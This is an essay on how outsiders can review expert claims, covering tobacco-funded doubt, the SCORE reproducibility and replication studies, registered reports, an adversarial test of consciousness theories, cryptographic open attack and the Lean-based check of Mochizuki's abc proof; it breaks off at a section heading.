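The case against outsiders is that they can easily be independent while knowing nothing about the subject. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2019) describes experts who judge questions in a field where they lack either the evidence or the skill to interpret it. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested these treatments and found no benefits, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

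Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: the other field has nothing relevant to add, the trespasser's own evidence settles the question, or the trespasser's skills carry over. He thinks trespassers rarely have good grounds for any of them. Studies of learning suggest that skills carry over less well as the new setting becomes less familiar. In one study, historians of other subjects interpreted documents about a battle in the American Revolution better than school pupils did, but worse than specialists in American history.

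People can also apply a skill where it doesn't fit. When researchers told pupils that a ship had 26 sheep and 10 goats on board and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. An outsider with a favourite statistical test can make the same mistake. General advice such as "consider other explanations" doesn't help someone who doesn't know what the other explanations are. Reading also can't supply the tacit skill that Collins's laser builders needed.

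In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noah Smith asked who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is a serious objection when an idea is entrenched, because specialists who define the boundaries can dismiss any critic as a trespasser. Ballantyne allows people to ignore a field whose methods they know to be unreliable, such as astrology, but warns that calling a field worthless is easier than telling whether it is. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassing is justified more often than most philosophers recognise, as long as the trespasser knows whom to defer to and how.

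Ballantyne objects to confident verdicts on another field's questions, not to investigating them, and he allows experts to answer the parts of a question that fall within their own competence. A statistician can therefore point out that a study of mastectomy compared very different groups of patients without trespassing, but would probably be trespassing if they went on to recommend an operation for a particular patient.

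### Manufactured doubt

Some people pay for outside criticism because they profit from uncertainty. In 1954 the main American cigarette companies announced that they would fund research on smoking and health. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product." In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the industry used scientists and research funding to suggest that the link between smoking and disease was unsettled.

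From 1979 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, directed a programme that gave $45 million of a tobacco company's money to medical research. Some of the money paid for good science, but research into other causes of disease also helped the industry argue that nobody could be sure cigarettes caused disease.

Even honest critics can be useful to a sponsor. Ballantyne reports that makers of vitamin C tablets funded Pauling's campaign against conventional medicine, and Pauling may have believed everything he said.

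Honest sceptics also ask for more evidence, so the request alone doesn't show bad faith. Critics are more likely to be acting in bad faith if they won't say what evidence would satisfy them, or if they change their demand each time someone meets it. A specialty can also misuse the charge of manufacturing doubt by making it against critics who have found a real error.

### Outsiders who can't get a hearing

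Some outsiders say they can see an elementary error and explain it in a sentence, but to publish the explanation they would have to spend years learning the field's vocabulary, running an experiment and satisfying referees who make the same error. Roughly 13,000 brain-imaging papers have no apparent correction for multiple tests, which suggests that elementary errors can be common.

Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner's complaint that a specialist can always catch a generalist using the vocabulary slightly wrong. It also reports that proposals combining several disciplines are 20 to 30 percent less likely to win funding than comparable single-discipline proposals, and that interdisciplinary papers take about 30 percent longer to get through peer review. Those figures could reflect prejudice, but work that crosses fields may also be harder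 to judge.

Evidence that outsiders can help comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies posted 166 research problems they had been unable to solve. Outside scientists solved 30 percent of them within six months, and people whose expertise was further from the problem were more likely to succeed. However, a company can usually test a proposed solution, so it can reject wrong answers with little effort. A specialty that can't easily tell which critics are right may spend months on each critic.

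An outsider with a one-sentence criticism can first take it to an insider instead of a journal. The insider can often tell within a day whether the outsider has misunderstood something, and can publish the criticism if it is right. This won't work if every insider who understands the criticism is afraid to repeat it, as someone without tenure might be.

### Putting a panel together

Ballantyne suggests that perhaps nobody should work alone when judging questions outside their own field. A panel of insiders and outsiders is the obvious way to follow that advice. One such team is checking a disputed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory.

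The panel and the specialty should first agree in writing on which version of the claim the panel will check, what result would count against it, and when the review will end. This stops outsiders from refuting something nobody believes, and stops either side from asking for more evidence indefinitely.

Whoever appoints the panel can test candidates before choosing them. Hossain and colleagues recommend trying AI judges on a small set of questions with known answers, to measure their accuracy and find the mistakes they share. A paper with planted errors would test people in the same way. Suppose it contains ten errors. Anna finds numbers 1 to 7, Ben finds 1 to 6, and Chloe finds 6 to 9. Ben finds more errors than Chloe, but Anna and Ben together catch only seven, while Anna and Chloe catch nine.

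Chloe's lower score would matter more if the panel voted on whether the claim was true. It matters less when reviewers list specific errors, because a reviewer who finds one can show it to the others, who can check whether it is real. For this reason, a panel should vote as little as possible.

Insiders should supply context without having a veto. They can explain an abbreviation, point out a missing paper, or say why a standard test doesn't suit the data. It helps to include one who accepts the claim and one who doubts it, since they will probably raise different points. The panel should decide what to do with their comments and send its report to the specialty and to whoever commissioned the review at the same time. Insiders who disagree can publish a reply alongside it. Insiders are usually the best people to repair the work afterwards, for the same reason that Myers let programmers fix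 their own bugs.

Independent funding is hard to arrange because the people who care enough to pay for a review often want a particular answer. A funder with a stake in the result can reduce the problem by handing over the whole budget at the start and giving up any right to choose the reviewers or delay the report.

### Signs that a review is unfit

A reader who cannot judge the science can still reject some reviews, and the warning signs are the same whether the reviewers are attacking a specialty or defending it.

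One sign that reviewers lack independence or competence is that they don't address the best evidence against their conclusion. A review doesn't test a specialty's claim if it criticises the weakest early study and never mentions the largest later one, or if it defends the claim by answering only the least informed critics.

A sponsor with a stake in the results is another warning sign, especially if the sponsor chose the reviewers or could stop publication, though it doesn't prove the findings wrong. The designers of violence-prediction tools who re-analysed studies of their own tools had an obvious stake, but they also included unpublished studies that earlier reviewers had left out. A reader should check such choices about which studies to include more carefully than usual.

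The third sign is that reviewers apply their standards to one side only, as some defenders of radical mastectomy did. A reader can check for this by asking whether the reviewers would have accepted the same methods if the study had reached the opposite result. Many of the orthopaedic referees in Emerson's experiment apparently would not have accepted them.

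## Ways to run an outside review, and what each has found

Independent and competent reviewers still have to decide how to test the claim. They could rerun the original calculation in an afternoon or spend years collecting new data in several laboratories. More time and money don't always produce a better review, because each method misses some kinds of error even when done well.

The largest comparison comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes how SCORE's 865 researchers took claims from papers published in 62 social and behavioural science journals from 2009 to 2018 and tested samples of them through reproduction, robustness checks and replication.

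### Rerunning the original analysis

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers. Data were available for 144 of them, or 24 percent. For another 38, the team could rebuild the dataset from original sources such as census records. Analysts tested 143 papers. Their results matched the published ones exactly for 54 percent of these papers and at least approximately for 74 percent.

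An approximate match had to come within 15 percent of the original figures, or within 0.05 for a p-value (the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect). This standard is fairly loose, since a p-value could move from 0.04 to 0.08, across the usual line for statistical significance, and still count as a match.

Success depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with:

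| What the analysts had | At least approximate match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 91% | 77% |
| The authors' data only | 73% | 43% |
| A dataset rebuilt from public sources | 38% | 11% |

The middle row comes from the accepted manuscript of Miske and colleagues' paper, and the manuscript's other figures are within three points of the published ones. An analyst who rebuilds a dataset has to guess how the authors cleaned it and may guess wrong, so the low rates in the last row don't show that those authors made more mistakes. Authors who share their code may also be more careful, so the table can't show how much sharing itself helps.

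The team confirmed the numbers at least approximately for about 105 of the 600 papers, or 18 percent. Most of the others have not been checked, so their numbers may still be right. The manuscript reports that data were available for 54 percent of papers in political science, 39 percent in economics and 3 percent in education. Newer papers may do better, since the share of these journals that require authors to share data rose from 27 percent in 2018 to 52 percent in 2025, according to *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a press release about the study.

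### Paying people to find errors

Software companies often pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. ERROR, a project that began at the University of Bern in 2024, applies the idea to published research. It pays a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. The authors have to agree to the review, partly because the reviewer needs their data and code.

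A paid reviewer can rerun the code, check whether it does what the paper describes, and judge whether the conclusion follows from the numbers. Unlike an ordinary referee, she has a bonus that gives her a reason to keep looking after the first mistake. The bonus also gives her a reason to exaggerate, so somebody else has to judge how serious each error is.

At least one ERROR report has found a major error, so the method can work. The reports don't show how common such errors are, because authors who suspect a problem in their paper are unlikely to volunteer it for review.

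The journal Science reported in April 2026 that ERROR was having trouble recruiting reviewers. Low pay may be part of the reason, since a reviewer who spends 40 hours on a check earns 25 francs an hour before any bonus. Few people have both the statistical skill and the knowledge of the subject, and those who do often work in the same specialty as the authors, who may later referee their papers or grant applications. A funder could pay more, but reviewers might still worry about offending the authors unless it recruited people from neighbouring fields or let reviewers stay anonymous.

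### Giving the same data to several analysts

A result can be free of mistakes and still depend on a choice that another competent analyst would have made differently, such as which participants to exclude. Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, measured how often this happens. They took one claim from each of 100 studies and, for each claim, gave the original data to at least five analysts, who independently chose how to test it.

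Only 34 percent of the reanalyses produced an estimate within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. That margin is very narrow, equivalent to about a third of a centimetre in the height of adult men. With a margin four times as wide, 57 percent matched.

The analysts' conclusions are more useful to a reader. In 74 percent of reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original paper. In 24 percent the analyst found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2 percent the opposite effect. These are shares of reanalyses, so they don't show how many studies had unanimous support. If each analyst independently had a 74 percent chance of agreeing with the paper, all five would agree in 22 percent of studies. If the disagreements were concentrated in a few studies, the share with unanimous support could be close to 74 percent.

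When analysts disagree, the original paper may still be right, since some reanalyses use weaker methods. If nearly all the reanalyses find a smaller effect than the paper did, its authors may have reported the most favourable of several analyses. If the results fall on both sides of the paper's estimate, the data probably can't answer the question very precisely.

No number of analysts can repair bad data, however. If a questionnaire measures stress poorly, they will all inherit the problem.

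### Collecting new data

Replication avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on the original data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested claims from 164 papers, using newly collected data or existing data that the original researchers had not used. Each replication team registered its plan in advance, after receiving comments from independent reviewers and from an original author if one was willing.

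Forty-nine percent of the papers replicated by the most common standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction. About 10 percent gave a significant result in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the typical effect went from explaining about 6 percent of the variation to explaining 1 percent.

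The 49 percent success rate depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 measures, and the rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. Suppose, using the project's median sample sizes and effects, that an original study of 206 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 people finds 0.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.18. The replication succeeds if it only has to find a statistically significant effect in the same direction, but it fails if its confidence interval has to include the original correlation.

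| Measure of success | Result in the example | SCORE papers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies combined show a significant effect | Success (combined correlation 0.14) | 74.8% |
| The replication alone is significant in the same direction | Success | 49.3% |
| The original estimate lies inside the replication's confidence interval | Failure (0.25 is above 0.18) | 28.6% |

Combining the studies is lenient because SCORE replicated only positive results, so every combined estimate already includes one study that supports the claim. The measure in the last row is strict because it ignores uncertainty in the original estimate and counts a replication as a failure even if the effect is much larger than the original. Even if both studies in the example had measured the same true correlation without bias, the original estimate would have fallen inside the replication's interval only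 about 69 percent of the time. The 28.6 percent is still low, but the fair benchmark is roughly 69 percent, not 100.

Reviewers should therefore choose a measure of replication success that fits the decision they have to make, and choose it before they see the results. Someone who wants to know whether an effect exists can ask whether the replication is significant in the same direction as the original. Someone deciding whether a treatment is worth its price needs to know how large the effect is, and can learn more from comparing the estimates.

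A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. The SCORE replications had a median power of 99.6 percent to detect an effect as large as the original one, but published effects are often inflated, and a smaller true effect is harder to detect. A study of 545 people, for example, would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about 35 percent of the time. Replicators may also make mistakes or unknowingly change something important. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as its example of a president. A team repeating it today could use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about.

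Defenders of a claim can always find some difference between a replication and the original study, so it helps to ask them beforehand which differences would matter. Many Labs 5 repeated disputed psychology replications with better protocols, and the results hardly changed.

A successful replication can mislead too, because both studies may share a flaw. If surgeons had compared another group of New York patients with another group from Detroit, radical mastectomy would probably have looked just as good the second time.

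Replications are expensive, so a reviewer may want a forecast of the result before paying for one. In SCORE, people who predicted which claims would replicate were right 76 to 78 percent of the time, according to the Center for Open Science. These figures come from whichever way of scoring the forecasts worked best. None of the three automated methods was consistently effective, but they came from a programme that began in 2019, so their results are weak evidence about what current AI models could do.

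### Deciding to publish before the results exist

In a registered report, researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis, and referees review these before anyone has results. If the journal accepts the plan, it agrees to publish whatever the researchers find, as long as they follow the plan. The researchers can be insiders, so a registered report isn't automatically an outside review, but it removes two of the main ways insiders filter results.

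*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

The 44 percent is plausible, since tests with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false positive rate would produce it if about 52 percent of the hypotheses were true. The 96 percent is higher than honest testing with that power should produce, even if every hypothesis were true.

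Selective publication is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose researchers who write ordinary papers test equally good hypotheses and get 44 positive results and 56 negative ones. To reach 96 percent, journals would have to publish all 44 positive results and only about 2 of the negative ones, which is more selective than they were with the antidepressant trials. P-hacking and writing the hypothesis after seeing the data probably also contribute. Researchers may also choose the format when they doubt a hypothesis, for example to repeat someone else's surprising result, in which case some of the gap isn't due to bias.

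Other comparisons show a difference in the same direction, though it is smaller in at least one field. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sport and exercise science in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*. Results supported the first hypothesis in 70 percent of registered reports and 86 percent of ordinary papers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all hypotheses, the figures were 54 and 79 percent. The study included only ten registered reports, so two or three unusual papers could account for much of that gap.

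*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers and also found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. In a much smaller comparison, of 12 papers of each type, some ordinary papers showed signs that the authors had invented the hypothesis after seeing the results, and no registered report did. In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), researchers who reviewed both types of paper on 19 criteria preferred the registered reports. The center promotes the format, and more careful researchers may be more likely to choose it.

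Registered reports can't correct a claim that a specialty accepted years ago unless somebody tests it again. And if everyone in the specialty trusts a faulty measurement, the referees will approve a study that uses it, and the journal will publish a misleading result even though the study was reported honestly.

### Making rivals agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of competing theories design an experiment together and agree in advance on what each result would mean. The method suits disputes where each side has plenty of evidence from its own experiments and dismisses the other side's.

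A 2021 survey counted 29 theories of consciousness, according to The New York Times (2025), and researchers mostly ran experiments to support their own. Starting in 2018, a group of neuroscientists recruited supporters of two leading theories to test the theories against each other.

According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when regions near the front of the brain broadcast information about it to the rest of the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network affect one another as a whole. Supporters of this second theory expect to find the right kind of network mainly towards the back of the brain.

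*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that supporters of both theories helped to design. They also helped to set the criteria for passing or failing, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds at a time. The teams scanned some participants' brains with MRI, measured magnetic fields outside the heads of others, and recorded from electrodes that doctors had already placed inside the skulls of patients with epilepsy.

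| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Integrated information theory's prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what a person sees? | The front is necessary | Mostly the back, and the front adds nothing | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but the front showed little or no sign of which way a face was turned |
| What happens while a picture stays on screen? | A burst of activity at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it is visible | The front responded when pictures appeared but not when they disappeared, and some activity at the back lasted |
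| Which areas synchronise? | Front and back, briefly | Areas within the back, throughout | The planned analysis supported neither theory, and an exploratory one fitted the workspace theory better |

The missing second burst was the most serious result for the workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes at the front showed the predicted pattern, although many responded when the pictures appeared. The same analysis found the pattern in visual areas, so the method could detect it. For integrated information theory, the main failure was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back. That evidence is weaker, because only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas involved, compared with 472 at the front.

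Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory replied that the results confirmed their main claim, that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. They suggested that synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, mentioned the shortage of electrodes, and complained that the neutral team had chosen electrodes by a looser rule than the registered one. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the same data. Ferrante and colleagues regard the change to a blank screen as a clear change in what people experienced, though workspace supporters could argue that people hardly noticed the pictures disappearing.

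Researchers outside the two camps objected to the test itself. Hakwan Lau, who has a theory of his own, refereed the paper and thought the team had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and said the experiment had not tested its fundamental claims. The theory's supporters answered that the letter had "much fervor and little fact", according to The New York Times.

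The critics were partly right. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that each theory's mathematical or computational core is hard to test directly, so they tested its claims about particular brain regions. Supporters can revise those claims and keep the rest of the theory. Other theories also share some of the predictions, so confirming one of those wouldn't have singled out the theory being tested.

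The collaboration still gave each theory a failed prediction in an experiment that its own supporters had approved, which separate experiments had not done. Those supporters can't easily blame incompetent outsiders. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who was not part of the study, told the newspaper that the most to hope for was that "other people may change their minds". That seems right, so the method is more useful to undecided readers than to the two camps. Rivals could get more out of such a test by agreeing beforehand which part of their theory they would give up if a prediction failed.

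The work took about seven years from planning to publication, and it isn't finished. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the theories in monkeys and mice.

### Inviting everyone to attack

Cryptographers publish the full design of a new code or signature scheme and invite anyone to break it. They trust it only after skilled people have tried for years and failed.

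HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers and submitted as a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review, Anthropic announced in "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude" that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on it. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 worth of computing.

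The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 makes it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. The review found the weakness late, but before anyone had put HAWK into use.

Something similar had happened without AI. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, broke SIKE, another candidate in the US government's search for quantum-resistant standards. Cryptographers had studied the idea behind it for more than ten years. The attack used a theorem that a mathematician had published in 1997 for unrelated reasons. The attack recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

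In both cases, the main evidence for security was that experts had tried to break the scheme and failed. Their failure is good evidence that the scheme resists the kinds of attack they tried, but much weaker evidence that it resists an attack that uses an idea from another branch of mathematics or takes more patience than people usually have. Ten more years of review by the same people may therefore add little.

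Open attack works well in cryptography because a successful attack is easy to verify. If someone forges a signature, anyone can check it, and the attacker's credentials don't matter. Most research claims can't be checked so easily. Nobody can refute a theory of depression by running a program, for example. Researchers can make their claims easier to test by publishing their data and code and naming a result that would show they were wrong. They should also offer a reward, because few people will attack a claim without one.

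### Choosing a form of review

The choice depends mainly on what kind of error the reviewer suspects:

| Suspected problem | Check to start with | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers or faulty code | Reproduction or a paid error-hunter | Hours to weeks of one person's time | Bad data, or a chance result |
| A result that depends on how someone analysed the data | Robustness check | Time from five or more analysts | Bad data |
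| A chance result, or missing negative results | Replication, preferably as a registered report | A new study | Flaws that both studies share |
| Two camps that reject each other's evidence | Adversarial collaboration | Several laboratories for several years | Assumptions that both camps share |
| A hidden weakness in something that must withstand every attack | Open attack with a reward | The reward, plus the attackers' time | Attacks nobody has thought of |

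Mathematical proofs have an option of their own, which is to have a computer check every step.

A reviewer with only a few days should ask for the data and code and rerun the analysis behind the most important number. If the authors refuse, the reviewer can report that nobody outside the team has been able to check the number, though a refusal doesn't show that the authors are wrong.

With a few thousand francs, the reviewer can pay someone to examine one paper thoroughly. The best choice is the paper most of the other evidence relies on, and citation tracing can identify it. If there is enough money for a new study, one large replication is usually better than several small ones, because small studies that find nothing leave the question open. An adversarial collaboration is worth paying for only if both camps will commit in writing and someone outside the dispute needs the answer.

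It makes sense to start with the cheap checks, since finding a coding error can make an expensive replication unnecessary. But a reviewer shouldn't stop just because the paper passes them. The SCORE project found that its different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so even if a paper's numbers reproduce exactly, its results may not replicate when someone collects new data.

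## Checking a proof by computer: the disputed abc proof

A mathematical proof is valid only if each step follows from earlier ones, so new data can't test it. Usually a few specialists read the proof and everyone else trusts them. That works badly when a proof is very long, or when only its author's circle can follow it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but couldn't check everything. Hales decided to have a computer check it instead.

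### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper, she writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and notes that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). In Lean, she also has to give the definition of "even" and cite the rule that turns 2m + 2n into 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel checks that each rule produces the line she claims. If any line fails, Lean rejects the proof.

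A mathematician writing a proof in Lean can cite theorems from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Even so, formalizing a long proof used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, written for other proof assistants, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. AI now does most of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's last theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days.

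The kernel's result does not depend on who wrote the proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, including people who could not follow the argument.

### What users still have to trust

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's last theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and all n ≥ 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

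Someone would notice that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of a worthless theorem.

Definitions can hide the same problem. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Sometimes the code doesn't state the advertised theorem. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its AI-generated results in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise,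 but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled.

A proof can also rest on something unproved. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or add an axiom of their own, and a built-in command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stronger precautions for code that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. A tool called Comparator then builds the proof in isolation, so that the proof can't interfere with the check, and confirms that it proves that exact statement. Users still have to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, Comparator and whoever wrote the statement.

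This list is short, and most of it has nothing to do with the specialty that produced the proof. If a formal proof is complete, outsiders only need to understand the definitions used in its final statement. The author can invent strange objects along the way, because the kernel checks that they lead to the conclusion. Insiders still have to write the proof, or explain it well enough for someone else to write it.

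### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture suits this kind of check because its statement needs only whole numbers. It concerns two positive whole numbers, a and b, that share no prime factor, and their sum, c. It compares c with the product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, and their product is 330, much larger than 15. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, less than 32.

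Sums like the second are unusual, though there are infinitely many of them. According to the conjecture, c rarely exceeds the product by much. More precisely, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many sums have a c larger than the product raised to that exponent. With an exponent of 1.1, the second example is no longer an exception, since 30 to the power 1.1 is about 42.

Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS), announced a proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012. It fills four papers, about 720 pages in print, and uses a new theory he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT).

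The arithmetic behind the strategy is simple. Suppose h is the quantity to be bounded, and someone shows that N times h is at most h + C, for some N greater than 1 and a fixed error C. Then h is at most C/(N − 1). If N is 4 and C is 30, for example, h is at most 10. The hard part is proving that N times h exceeds h by no more than C.

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, explains the idea using powers. Raising numbers to a power preserves multiplication but not addition. For example, (2 × 3)² equals 2² × 3², but (2 + 3)² is 25, while 2² + 3² is 13. He takes two copies of a number system and links them only through structures that this operation preserves, such as multiplication. He then tries to reconstruct enough of the rest to compare sizes. The reconstruction leaves some controlled vagueness, which contributes to the error C. Theorem 3.11 of the third paper describes the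 reconstruction, and he draws the crucial inequality from it in Corollary 3.12.

### The objection from Scholze and Stix

Few people could read the papers. In the first years, a small group that included Go Yamashita, Yuichiro Hoshi and Mohamed Saïdi gave seminars and wrote surveys. They warned newcomers not to rely on their usual intuitions, according to Project LANA (2026), a group that later examined the proof, while many outside experts couldn't tell which steps needed checking. To judge the proof, a mathematician had to spend years learning the theory, mostly from people who already accepted it.

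In March 2018 two German number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and Hoshi. They concluded that the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 had a flaw that no small change could repair.

Scholze and Stix's argument used a diagram of six copies of the number line, joined by arrows that convert values on one copy to values on another. A diagram commutes if every route between the same two points gives the same answer, just as converting dollars to yen should give the same amount directly or through euros. This one doesn't commute, because one route multiplies by the average of the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and so on up to some n², and the other multiplies by 1. The average is 11 when n is 5, and it grows roughly with the square of n. They argued that making the routes agree would put a factor of that size into the inequality,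 which would then be too weak to prove abc.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified the theory wrongly by treating objects as identical when the theory deliberately keeps them distinct. He agreed that their diagram doesn't commute, but denied that his proof relied on it. Each side thought the other had misunderstood something basic, and most mathematicians couldn't check either claim themselves.

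The four papers appeared in 2021 in *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, a journal that Mochizuki's own institute runs and of which he was chief editor. The journal gave the papers to a special committee that excluded him and was led by two of his colleagues, Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa. Excluding Mochizuki dealt with his personal conflict of interest but not with the institute's, since the institute had been the centre of work on the theory. The journal didn't publish the referees' reports, so outsiders can't see how the referees answered the objection to Corollary 3.12. Publication did little to settle the dispute, because critics thought the published version still hadn't resolved that objection.

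### Project LANA

Fumiharu Kato, a mathematician now at ZEN University in Japan, began planning a computer check in autumn 2023. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) lists five core members, supported by about seven junior researchers:

- Kato, who leads the project
- Johan Commelin of Utrecht University
- Kiran Kedlaya of the University of California, San Diego
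- Adam Topaz of the University of Alberta
- Yuichiro Hoshi of RIMS

The team wanted some distance from Mochizuki so it could judge independently, but it also needed someone who understood IUT deeply. Kato persuaded Hoshi to become an active member in December 2024. Hoshi is as much an insider as anyone except Mochizuki. He took part in the 2018 discussions in Kyoto, and Mochizuki names him as a collaborator on a separate effort to formalize the theory. Kato had also written a popular book about IUT. On the other side, Commelin and Topaz had led a project that used Lean to check a difficult proof at Scholze's request.

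One of the project's financial backers is Nobuo Kawakami, a businessman who in 2023 offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw in IUT. The team is therefore not fully independent, financially or otherwise. But its ties also help it, because having Hoshi on the team makes it harder for Mochizuki's supporters to dismiss its questions as ignorant.

The members first tried to understand the disputed step well enough to write it in Lean. At a week-long meeting in February 2025, they ran into what they called the "wall", and at first they couldn't tell whether the difficulty lay in the papers or in their own understanding. They held four more meetings and by February 2026, in San Diego, had narrowed the difficulty to whether one particular diagram commutes.

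Project LANA's diagram differs from the one Scholze and Stix drew. It shows two ways to match one copy of the number line with another. The first uses the full number system, including addition. The second discards much of that structure and reconstructs the necessary parts, which involves some choices. The question is whether any permitted choice makes the second matching equal to the first. The team believes that if one does, Corollary 3.12 and the abc conjecture will follow.

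In its interim report of July 2026, Project LANA said it had not reconstructed a proof of this step, and it gave no final verdict on IUT. It agreed with Scholze and Stix that their diagram doesn't commute and that repairing it would ruin the inequality. But it thought Mochizuki's intended argument didn't use that diagram, because he compares two calculations made on the same side of the link, not values from opposite sides. The team called the equation this argument needs "not manifestly false". Many members thought the original paper contained no proof that could be formalized, but not all agreed.

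The report rejects the best-known argument that Mochizuki's strategy can't work, but it casts doubt on the claim that he has carried the strategy out. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) stresses that the team still doesn't know whether it has found a real gap or has failed to understand something.

Mochizuki's supporters could also accuse Project LANA of oversimplifying. The team replaced one of the theory's central objects with a simpler one and took many earlier results on trust. Its view that these simplifications are harmless for the step in question is plausible but unproved. Outsiders can't easily check the team's code, because the report contradicts itself about whether the July release included it.

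Still, two groups of capable mathematicians have got stuck at the same passage, and the second could consult an expert from Mochizuki's circle. It seems fair to expect Mochizuki to write the step out in full.

### Mochizuki's own Lean code

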